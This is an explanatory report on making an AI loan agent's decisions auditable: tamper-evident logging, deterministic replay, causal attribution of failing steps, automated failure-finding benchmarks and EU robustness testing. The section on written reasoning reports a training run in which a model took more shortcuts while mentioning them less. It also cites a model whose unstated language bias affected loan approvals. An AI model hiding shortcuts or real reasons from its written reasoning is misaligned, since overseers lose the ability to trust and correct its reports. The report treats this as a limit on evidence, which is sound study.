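Anyone with enough access can edit an ordinary log without leaving a trace. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) note that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against this. Buscemi and colleagues, however, include tamper-evident logs among the controls they propose for checking human oversight under the Act. Such logs can still be changed, but a later check reveals any change.

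Protecting records from alteration starts with computing a hash of each entry, which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256, a standard method. If someone changes an income figure in an entry, the entry will no longer match its hash. However, they can replace the hash too if it is stored next to the entry.

**A hash chain** makes records harder to alter by including each entry's hash in the next entry. Step 5 of a log contains the hash of step 4, so step 5's own hash depends on it, and so on through the log. Anyone who edits step 4 must recalculate its hash and every later one to hide the change.

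Someone who controls the whole log can easily rebuild the entire chain. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a small library that builds such chains. The library checked 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds, so checking a year of the loan agent's log, with 600,000 entries, would take about seven seconds. It also detected all 2,000 alterations that Nakrani made, but none of the tests involved rebuilding the entire chain, which Nakrani acknowledges would defeat the library. At the recording speed he measured, a forger could rebuild the chain for the whole year in less than half a minute.

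**A Merkle tree** summarises many entries in a single hash, called the root, which changes if any entry changes. The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left. With 600,000 entries, the first round of pairing leaves 300,000 hashes, the second leaves 150,000, and the twentieth leaves one.

The tree also makes it possible to check one entry without seeing the others. To prove that step 4 belongs to the year's log, the lender provides the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. The applicant's lawyer combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root:

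log₂ 600,000 ≈ 19.2, so the proof needs 20 hashes

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The lawyer sees hashes in place of other applicants' data. With a simple hash chain, she would need far more of the log to make the same check.

**An external timestamp** prevents the lender from changing the root undetected. The lender sends the root to an independent timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the result. The authority receives only 32 bytes and learns nothing about any applicant. If the lender later changes an entry, the new root will not match the signed one.

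The lender should timestamp its records more often than once a year. On a working day with 200 applications, the agent writes 2,400 entries, so a daily tree needs only 12 hashes per proof, or 384 bytes. A timestamp at six o'clock shows that the entries existed by then, but it cannot reveal a change made at five. Daily timestamps would therefore expose an edit made after a complaint arrives the following week, but an officer could still hide a mistake the same afternoon. Hourly timestamps would leave less time to make such a change undetected.

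### A recorder for AI agents

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these methods in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python that records an agent's proposed action, the rules it was checked against, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It groups entries into Merkle trees and publishes their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. They then altered a log of 10,000 invented events in four ways, at ten positions each:

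| Alteration | Ordinary log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With published roots added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two conflicting histories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. A bigger problem is that a lender could keep two conflicting logs, one in which the officer opened the tax return and one in which she did not. Each would pass every internal check, and the lender could have both timestamped and show whichever suited it. Sending each day's root to the software company as well would prevent this, unless the two companies colluded.

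The recorder needed a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. For the loan agent, that would be less than a millisecond per application and about 307 MB a year. The workload was artificial except for 38 events from a coding agent, so a lender should measure the overhead on its own system. Still, the overhead is so low that performance is not a good reason to leave a log unprotected.

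The blockchain is harder to justify. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing one root per working day would cost less than a dollar a year on a cheap secondary network and about $1,700 on the main Ethereum network. Its advantage is that the parties need not agree beforehand on whom to trust. But the lender and its suppliers can name a timestamp authority in their contracts. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this may be cheaper and simpler, though they did not test it. The applicant has no say in the choice, but she only has to trust the authority not to forge a date for the lender.

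The prototype also offers a way to delete personal data while keeping lasting proof. It stores the full content separately, and the chain and trees cover only a short record containing the content's hash. The lender could delete the text after two years, as its storage plan requires, and still verify the rest of the log. Compliance with data-protection law depends on whether the remaining hashes and details can still be linked to a person.

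### True entries and missing entries

None of this proves that an entry was true when the agent wrote it. If the model took €23,600 from the wrong line of the tax return, the hash protects that figure just as securely as it would the correct one.

Hashes also cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If a developer's shortcut lets the agent search the credit bureau without calling the recorder, the chain will be unbroken even though the search is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee a complete log. They suggest that special hardware could one day confirm that the agent was running unmodified recording software, but they have not built this.

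The lender can look for missing entries by comparing the log with records that other companies keep for their own reasons. If the log shows 250,000 model calls for the year and the model's supplier bills for 251,000, the lender should ask about the other 1,000. They may be retries or the software company's morning tests, but they may also be calls that nobody logged. The lender can similarly check the logged searches against the credit bureau's invoice.

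## Reconstructing a decision and finding its cause

Suppose the records of the disputed refusal are complete and unaltered. The log shows that the model took €23,600 from line 31 of the applicant's tax return. The complaints staff conclude that it should have used another line, which gives €31,400. They still have to answer three questions, each of which requires different evidence.

They can find out what happened by reading the log. To find out whether it would happen again, they have to rerun part of the agent on the same input. To find out which step caused the refusal, they have to change a step and see whether the recommendation changes. The misread income may not be the cause, since the agent might also have recommended refusal at €31,400, for instance because of an old debt.

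*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, distinguishes three questions: what happened, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. If the credit-bureau search returns a stranger's debts, those debts influence the refusal but support no conclusion about the applicant. None of the benchmarks the survey catalogues tests a system on the whole chain, though it may have missed one that does, because it found works by following citations from 15 starting points.

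Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, points out that many logs hold enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate. A perfect replay of the refusal could confirm that the agent always uses line 31 of this form, but it could not show the lender whether last year's profit is a fair measure of a new business or whether the loan officer had time to check.

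### Four levels of record

Mahale published a specification in September 2026 that sorts records by what an investigator can do with them. It groups twelve requirements into levels that build on each other.

| Level | What an investigator can do | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Read whatever the provider chose to log under Article 12 | Nothing beyond the legal minimum |
| L1 | Put the steps of one decision in order and see what each produced | Step order and links, step types, inputs and outputs, a fixed rule that produces the outcome |
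| L2 | Change one step and rerun the rest under the original conditions | Reproducible randomness, token probabilities, details of the serving software and hardware, each tool's side effects, the outside data that the agent read |
| L3 | Defend the finding against a hostile expert | Longer storage, a complete trajectory across companies, effects reported with their direction and with the cases left out |

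The sample log entry for the tax return, with its step links and full text, brings the loan agent close to L1. Mahale's requirement for the outcome is harder to meet. The outcome must come from a recorded, versioned rule that contains no model call, because the model's own variation would otherwise obscure every measured effect. A recommendation that the language model writes itself does not meet this requirement. The software company could have the model extract the figures and let a fixed rule, such as a limit on repayments as a share of income, turn them into a recommendation. The replay would still not cover the loan officer's decision, since nobody can have her repeat it with only one fact changed.

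L2, which makes causal questions answerable, depends on how the model produces text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then uses a random number to pick one. Mahale wants that number to depend only on the trajectory's identifier, the step and the number of the repeat. An investigator can then change step 4 and still give step 9 its original random numbers. If the software instead takes its numbers from one running sequence, one extra early call shifts every later draw. Developers can build this in at the design stage without extra effort, but they can't add it to old records.

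The investigator also needs the outside data as they were at the time of the decision. The credit bureau may have corrected its file since March, so the replay has to use the saved search result and the time of the search. Searching again could also do harm, because some credit searches leave a mark that other lenders see. Under the specification, the company labels each tool by its side effects, and the replay must block unsafe tools and record each block.

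The most expensive requirement is to keep the model's probabilities for every token it might have chosen. If each of the agent's five model calls produces 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and each probability takes two bytes, the sum is:

50,000 × 5 × 500 = 125 million tokens a year

125 million × 100,000 × 2 bytes = 25 TB a year

That is about 2,000 times the size of the agent's log, though it would still fit on one or two large hard disks. Keeping only the 20 most likely tokens, at six bytes each, would reduce the total to 15 GB. Access is probably a bigger obstacle than storage, since a supplier's interface may return only a few probabilities, or none.

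The investigator needs these stored probabilities because without them, a replay would drift from the original for reasons unrelated to the change under investigation. Suppose a change at step 4 moves 18% of the probability at step 9 from some tokens to others. With both the original and new probabilities, the best matching method picks the original token 82% of the time, the highest possible rate. In Mahale's tests, reusing the same random number without the stored probabilities did worse, matching between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending partly on vocabulary size.

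Those tests used artificial probabilities, not a language model. No provider has tried to meet the specification, and Mahale estimated its costs by reasoning. He also planned to test whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight, such as the slowest or the one with the longest output, are those that determine a decision. He could not get access to a live regulated system, so he published the plan without results. The specification is a good design checklist, but nobody knows yet how often an L2 record would settle a real dispute.

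### Why a replay can give a different answer

Engineers often set a model's "temperature" to zero to make its output repeatable, but in practice the answers still vary, even though the software always picks the most probable token at that setting.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the variation to the way servers share work. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

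(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and its programs add numbers in whatever order is fastest for a batch of that size. The last digits of a probability therefore depend on how busy the server is. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text.

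To measure the effect, the researchers asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers came in 80 different versions. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the researchers switched to what they call batch-invariant programs, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

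A fixed random seed does not solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random choice among tokens, while batch-invariant serving fixes the arithmetic behind the probabilities. An investigator replaying the loan agent at an ordinary temperature needs both. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the processors can also alter the output. The effect is worst in reasoning models because a small early difference in their long chains of intermediate text can lead to a different line of argument. Mahale's specification includes serving details so that an investigator can tell these numerical differences from a real change in the agent.

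Popular serving software now offers deterministic modes, but they do not work equally well for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two such packages, vLLM and SGLang, in four configurations. Three of the four gave identical results in every comparison on a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every type of test on a Gemma model.

In one of those tests, which is close to what an investigator would do, the researchers had the model generate a response, then fed the same text back in and compared the probabilities for each token. On the Gemma model, the probabilities matched at between 3 and 192 of 384 positions across the four configurations. Most such differences are too small to change the text, but an investigator who had not stored the probabilities could not count on recalculating them exactly. Qin and colleagues built their own engine, with a computer-checked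 proof, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It runs on a single processor, and the guarantee does not extend to different hardware or software versions.

Deterministic modes can slow servers down, which may be why companies have mostly used them for debugging and verification. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs a repeatable answer can force its whole batch onto slower programs and cut the server's output by 56%. The slowdown is shrinking, though. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the shape of each calculation constant by padding it, and produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant serving.

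The software company behind the loan agent can't choose how the model's supplier runs its servers, so it would have to negotiate for a deterministic mode or run a downloadable model itself. It needs neither to answer the second question, whether the misreading would happen again. It can send the recorded input to the same model version 100 times and count how often the model picks line 31. If that happens in 30 of the 100 runs, the error recurs, with a true rate of roughly 22% to 40%. If it never happens, the error was probably rare, but the original log entry is still good evidence that it occurred. The company has to run this test before the supplier withdraws the version.

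### Which step caused the outcome

A simple way to measure a step's effect is to let the agent redo it, let everything afterwards run again, and compare the average outcome with what happened. Mahale uses a chain of four steps to show how this can go wrong:

1. An irrelevant step produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. Nothing later uses it.
2. A retrieval produces 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. Another irrelevant step does the same as the first.
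4. A tool call copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time and reverses it 10% of the time.

The outcome is half the retrieval's value plus half the tool call's value. In the run under investigation, the retrieval produced 1 and the tool call copied it, so the outcome was 1. Mahale then calculated each step's effect in three ways:

| Step | Later steps redrawn | Later randomness held fixed | Later steps frozen |
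|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. Irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the first column, the irrelevant first step has the same effect as the decisive retrieval. When the investigator reruns step 1 and everything after it, the retrieval also gets a new random draw. It comes out as 1 only half the time, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Rerunning from the retrieval itself gives the same result. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so collecting more data would not separate them.

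Holding the later randomness fixed solves this. When the investigator redoes step 1, the retrieval uses its original random number and again produces 1, so the outcome does not change. When she redoes the retrieval, it produces 0 half the time, and the tool call, using its original random number, copies that 0 to the outcome. The average outcome is 0.5, an effect of −0.50.

The last column shows the direct effect, which is the part that does not pass through later steps. The investigator holds the tool call at 1 and redoes only the retrieval. The outcome is then 1 or 0.5, averaging 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 comes from the tool call copying the retrieval. This split relies partly on pairing a retrieval of 0 with a tool call of 1, which the system would rarely produce, since a tool call that reads 0 returns 1 only one time in ten.

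An investigator might now conclude that a step with an effect of exactly zero did nothing. Mahale's chain has a counterexample. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval. With the randomness fixed, it reverses whatever the retrieval produces:

Retrieval 1, tool call 0: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Retrieval 0, tool call 1: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the retrieval's measured effect is exactly zero even though it changes both parts of the sum. The two paths cancel only because they have equal weight. Mahale tried five other weightings and found no exact zeros, but he kept equal weights because they are the worst case for his method. Something similar could happen in a loan agent if a retrieved document made the applicant's income look higher and also triggered a warning that counted against her.

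A second kind of zero is more likely to mislead the lender. If a step always gives the same answer, redoing it changes nothing, however important it is. If the model reads €23,600 from this tax return every time, redoing the step would show an effect of zero, although the €23,600 may have decided the refusal. When the output never changes, the step's effect hasn't been measured, so Mahale recommends reporting how often the output changed alongside the effect.

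The complaints staff should instead keep every earlier step as it was, replace €23,600 with €31,400, and run the later steps again. If the recommendation changes to approval, the misreading caused the refusal. If it stays at refusal, they should look for another reason before telling the applicant that the misreading was the cause.

Two correct methods can identify different causes for the same outcome if they test for different things. Mahale compared his measure with an earlier rule that picks the last step at which the outcome could still have changed. Over 60 runs of the chain, the earlier rule always identified the tool call, while his measure identified the retrieval 52 times. He does not consider the earlier rule wrong, since it finds the point at which the outcome became settled, while his measure finds the step whose own result made the difference. A report on the refusal should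 state which of these it is calling the "cause".

### How well automatic methods find the failing step

Rerunning an agent takes time, so researchers have also tried giving the log to a language model and asking it to find the error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first widely used test of this, Who&When, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best methods at the time identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. On the longest logs, accuracy for the exact step fell to nearly zero.

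Newer models and methods do much better on the same test, but longer logs are still difficult:

| Failed runs | Average steps | Exact step found | Agent or role found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | 9 | 54.0% | 66.7% | Guo and colleagues |
| Who&When, long logs | 29 | 39.3% | 82.1% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Software tasks | 28 | 26.8% | Not tested | Rahman and colleagues |
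| Computer-use tasks | 33 | 32.3% | Not tested | Rahman and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench, mixed tasks | 156 | 24.1% | 51.1% | Zhang, Feng and colleagues |

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, checks whether it used them faithfully, and then reviews the whole log again before identifying the cause of the failure. This suits the loan agent's error, because the tax return was correct but the model misused it. Analysing all 1,228 failed runs in the study cost about $1.90.

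Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 found the most failing steps in the long logs, and Opus 5 identified the responsible agent most often. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs, and in that case one more correct answer would raise a score by almost four points. Guo and colleagues reached 31.0% on the long logs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% for steps and 72.3% for agents after filtering out less relevant parts of the log.

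Guo and colleagues also tested their method on runs where other researchers had inserted an error. On one set of these runs, it found 80.9% of the failing steps, far more than on natural failures. The logs and systems also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the inserted errors alone. Still, a software company that tests its diagnostic tool only on inserted errors should expect it to do worse on failures that customers report.

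*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared six general-purpose models on software and computer-use tasks, and none found the first mistake in more than a third of runs. The table gives the best score for each kind of task. A much smaller model, trained for the paper on human annotations, did better, so part of the weakness seems to be a lack of training on this task. The paper also tested whether the six models could judge if a run had failed at all, whereas the other tests all begin with a known failure. Judging this was easier, but every model was biased towards either false alarms or missed failures. That matters to the lender because it cannot tell from a complaint whether the agent made a mistake.

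People disagree about causes too. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 students annotated long failed runs, some of which had more than one annotator. Pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements. A low score against this answer key may be partly because the question has several defensible answers. The 51.1% score for finding the responsible role is also less impressive given that always naming the most common role for each type of task would score 40.3%.

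The loan agent's log has 12 steps, about as many as the short logs in Who&When, so an automatic method might find the failing step about half the time. Guessing would find it 8% of the time. The method's answer is still too unreliable to put in a letter to an applicant, and a member of staff can read 12 steps. The methods could be more useful for deciding which part of the agent to examine first after 50 complaints. Even the 2025 methods, despite their errors on single runs, correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures overall.

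### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is another output of the model, and training can change what the text contains without changing what the model does. An investigator who reads "income is too low for this loan" therefore cannot assume that low income caused the decision.

Google described such a case on 13 October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%. The fall alone might have looked like an improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

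The lender should therefore give more weight to a problem mentioned in the reasoning than to the absence of one. If the model wrote that it had skipped the second page of the tax return, the complaints staff have a good lead, but they learn little if it mentioned no problem. Google's figures come from one model in training, so they don't show how often the loan agent's model does this. The software company can ask its supplier whether training ever penalised the reasoning text, and whether the interface returns the full text or only a summary.

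A model's answer may also omit information that its internal activity contains. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models that had processed a failed run. For one of these models, the classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a model's answer as a full account of the information it contains.

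The complaints staff can check most statements in the reasoning against other records. If the model wrote that it had compared the addresses, the log should contain both addresses and the result of the check. The staff can also test a stated reason for refusal, such as low income, by substituting the correct income and rerunning the later steps. If the application is still refused, the refusal had some basis other than the stated one.

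### Recovered data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A crash in Florida led to one of the best-known disputes over a system's records. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance software running drove through a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator.

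Her family and Angulo sued Tesla and asked for the data the car had recorded around the crash. Tesla said it did not have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer, and that Tesla later found a copy on its own servers. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. The plaintiffs' experts used the recovered data at trial to reconstruct what the car had detected before the impact and whether it had warned the driver.

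On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Juries don't explain their percentages, so nobody can say how much the recovered data influenced the verdict.

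The data helped to show what happened, but no replay could have produced the figure of 33%. If the driver had kept his eyes on the road, or if the car had stopped itself, the crash might not have happened. Both failures could count as decisive under the definition in Who&When, but the rule of naming only the earliest would leave one out. The disputed refusal has the same structure, so the lender's report should name both the model's misreading of the income and the loan officer's failure to notice it.

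The plaintiffs also depended on the company they were suing to search its own servers. The refused applicant is in a similar position because the lender and its suppliers hold every part of the trajectory. A shared trajectory identifier would at least let the lender ask each supplier for a particular record.

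## Setting and testing robustness requirements

Once the complaints staff know that the model took an income from the wrong line of a tax return, they can correct that applicant's file, but the correction doesn't help the next person who sends the same form. The software company has to measure how often the agent misreads such returns and decide what rate is low enough, so it needs a requirement that the agent can either meet or fail in a test.

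### What Article 15 requires

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle but sets no numbers for an "appropriate" level of accuracy or robustness. It requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but doesn't require the same for robustness. A lender could therefore read that the agent gets 98% of incomes right without learning how it handles photographed papers.

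*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025) defines accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for. The share of correct answers is only one way to measure it.

To be robust, a system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise when it interacts with people and other systems. A credit applicant may enter monthly income as yearly income, the credit bureau may time out, or a tax return may contradict a bank statement. Providers can address such problems with backups or fail-safe plans. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when something abnormal happens.

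Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the agent learned from every income figure a loan officer approved. Officers who miss nine in ten of its mistakes would send most misread incomes back to it as confirmed examples. To detect this, the company could have staff read a random sample of returns without seeing the agent's figures.

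### The missing European standard

Work on the European standard for robustness has hardly begun. In 2025, CEN planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of the series that includes the logging draft. CEN has since moved accuracy to Part 4, and it started a separate project on robustness, EN 18229-5, on 4 August 2026, 16 months before Article 15 applies to the loan agent. The logging standard is expected to take about 15 months from enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, the robustness draft would have had to enter enquiry in September 2026 to be ready in time.

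Until then, the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks is the closest substitute, although following it creates no presumption of conformity. Part 1, which Europe adopted as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), is a background report on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically. Part 3 (ISO, 2025) covers statistical methods and is still a draft, though members have finished voting on it. A 2024 ISO proposal would extend the approach to other kinds of AI.

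The series only partly fits the loan agent, because the agent combines a neural network with searches, ordinary software and a loan officer. Part 3's rules for planning a test are still useful. They require an organisation to describe the intended conditions of use, specify the disturbances the system should withstand, and set and justify a threshold before the assessment.

### A requirement in five parts

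"The agent is 99% robust" is not testable, because it leaves out what the agent withstands and how anyone would know. A testable requirement for the tax returns could look like this:

| Part | Requirement for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Self-employed people applying for personal loans; tax forms in use since 2025; agent 3.2.1 with language model 2028-01-20 |
| Disturbance | The applicant photographs the return by phone, tilted by up to 15 degrees, with shadows |
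| Metric | Share of returns from which the agent passes on a wrong net profit without flagging a problem |
| Threshold | Below 1%, while flagging no more than 10% of returns for a person to read |
| Confidence | 95%, using returns that the developers have never seen |

The limit on flags matters because an agent could otherwise avoid passing on wrong figures by flagging every return. The 1% error rate has to come from the risk analysis. If 4,000 applicants a year sent such photographs, a 1% error rate would mean 40 wrong incomes, and the company would have to work out how many of those led to wrongful refusals.

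The company should also specify what the agent ought to do. A tilted photograph should not change the income figure, but a missing page should make the agent flag the return. A test that counted every changed output as a failure would penalise the agent for flagging the missing page.

### How many returns to test

Suppose the company tests *n* photographed returns and the agent gets them all right. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%:

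(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1%, the result is 298.1, so the company needs 299 returns without a failure. For *p* = 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

The company can allow for some failures by planning a larger test. To support the same 1% claim, it needs 473 returns if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. It must choose the size before testing starts. If it plans for 299 returns, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

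The formula assumes independent trials. If a test uses ten photographs of each of 30 tax returns, the 300 trials are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands one return will probably fail on all ten of its photographs. *LEAF* (2026), which tests AI-controlled robots on 40 tasks in three versions each, has the same problem on a smaller scale. The paper cautions that its confidence intervals for the 120 results ignore the dependence between versions.

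### What each kind of test supports

| Test | Example for the loan agent | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Past returns that the developers never used | It works for applicants like earlier ones |
| Shifted data | A new tax form | It copes with that particular change |
| Corrupted or missing input | A blurred photograph or a lost page | It copes with, or flags, damage of that type and strength |
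| Rephrased input | The same facts in different words | The wording does not decide the outcome |
| Repeated runs | The same application 20 times | The same applicant gets the same result |
| Fault injection | The testers make the credit bureau time out | It recovers or stops safely |
| Formal guarantee | A proof about one component | A property holds for every input in a defined range |

For shifted data, ISO's draft compares performance under normal and changed conditions. If the agent reads 98% of incomes correctly on the old tax form and 93% on the new one, it fails a test that allows a drop of at most three percentage points. But an agent that drops from 70% to 69% passes, so the company should also set a minimum score.

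Testers can measure robustness to corrupted inputs by changing one thing at a time and counting the outputs that change when they shouldn't. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025) gives the example of software that detects false complaints. The testers randomly replace 5% of the words in each complaint and check whether its classification changes. Random replacement can also change the meaning, for instance by removing a "not", so someone has to check that the right answer is still the same. Similarly, changing a digit in an income of €23,600 creates a different income, for which a different output may be correct.

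Testers should increase each disturbance in steps. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) turned 100 school maths problems into 4,473 tests for four older models. All four got worse, but the level at which a model's accuracy collapsed depended on the type of change. The stronger models handled surface changes that preserved the meaning well. Passing a test with tilted photographs is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle blurred ones. ISO's draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances.

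### Different words, same facts

The broadest recent evidence on how wording affects performance comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests covered general research tasks and simulated airline customer service, with five repeated runs and five paraphrases of each task. Most models did almost as well with injected faults or reformatted data as without them. Many had more trouble with paraphrased tasks, though the newest models generally showed modest improvements.

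*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable effect of paraphrasing in four models. Each question asked for a single choice, such as whether to shelter a dog or a painting from the rain first. An agent has more opportunities to go wrong, since one altered step can affect all the later ones. Two other models had also screened the paraphrases, keeping 262 of 285, whereas nobody screens the letters that loan applicants write.

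In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Gemma 3 12B approved the same loan application more often when its English was flawless than when it was full of errors, by an average of 3.5 percentage points. The model's reasoning mentioned the language in only 1% of cases. Gemma is a small, older model, so the result may not carry over to the agent's model. The effect is still worth testing for, because the agent's explanations would probably not reveal it.

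The company also needs to know how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) found that models' loan approvals varied even when the applicant and text were identical. If the company ran each version once, it could mistake this variation for an effect of wording. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) avoids this problem by classifying one borrower's risk 100 times for each wording and temperature setting. Some responses began with the wrong risk class and then corrected it, which would matter if the agent's software read only the first answer.

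### When a tool fails

In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, tools failed with a probability of 20%, and most agents coped. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. It tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Tool problems accounted for 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures.

The two results are compatible because the second category also includes lookups that find nothing and actions whose conditions are not met. An agent can overcome a timeout by trying again, but if the credit bureau finds nobody under a misspelled name, the agent has to do something different. The software company should test both situations. It should also check the final result rather than the error messages, since many of the failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions. The loan agent could fail in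 the same way while its log shows "completed; no retries".

Retrying an action can do harm if the first attempt worked but returned an error. For example, a repeated credit search could leave a second mark on a loan applicant's file. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested an agent that activates customer accounts. Its success rate fell from 92% to 64% as the faults got worse, but stayed at 100% when extra software verified the tool calls. On an invoicing task, the agent succeeded at least 96% of the time even without this software, so the benefit depends on how risky it is to repeat an action.

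Buscemi and colleagues include a human fallback among the safeguards that assessors should review. The company can also test the fallback by cutting the connection to the credit bureau and counting how many applications reach a person.

### The same application, 20 times

An agent with an independent 5% chance of failure in each run will succeed in eight runs out of eight only 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). An agent that always fails on the same 5% of applications has the same average success rate, but it will handle the other 95% correctly in all eight runs. Running an application again can help only with the first agent's errors.

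Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times:

| Model | Success in a single run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 was dependable on nearly half the tasks and unreliable on the rest. With the same independent chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them in all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score almost the same on a single run, so a buyer who saw only those scores would miss the largest difference between them.

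Variation between runs is common elsewhere too. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran 12 models three times on each of 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit. In 30.6% of model-task combinations, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missed in one run were completed in another run of the same task, so these models were often able to do the steps they missed. In LEAF, models made two fresh attempts at robot tasks that had previously failed. The two attempts had the same outcome in 90.0% of pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72.2% for Sonnet 5.5.

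The software company could run the income step twice and send any disagreement to a person. If the model picks the wrong line of a certain return in 30% of runs, both runs will be wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and they will disagree 42% of the time, assuming the runs are independent and any wrong runs pick the same line. The check would not catch the error if the model picked that same wrong line every time.

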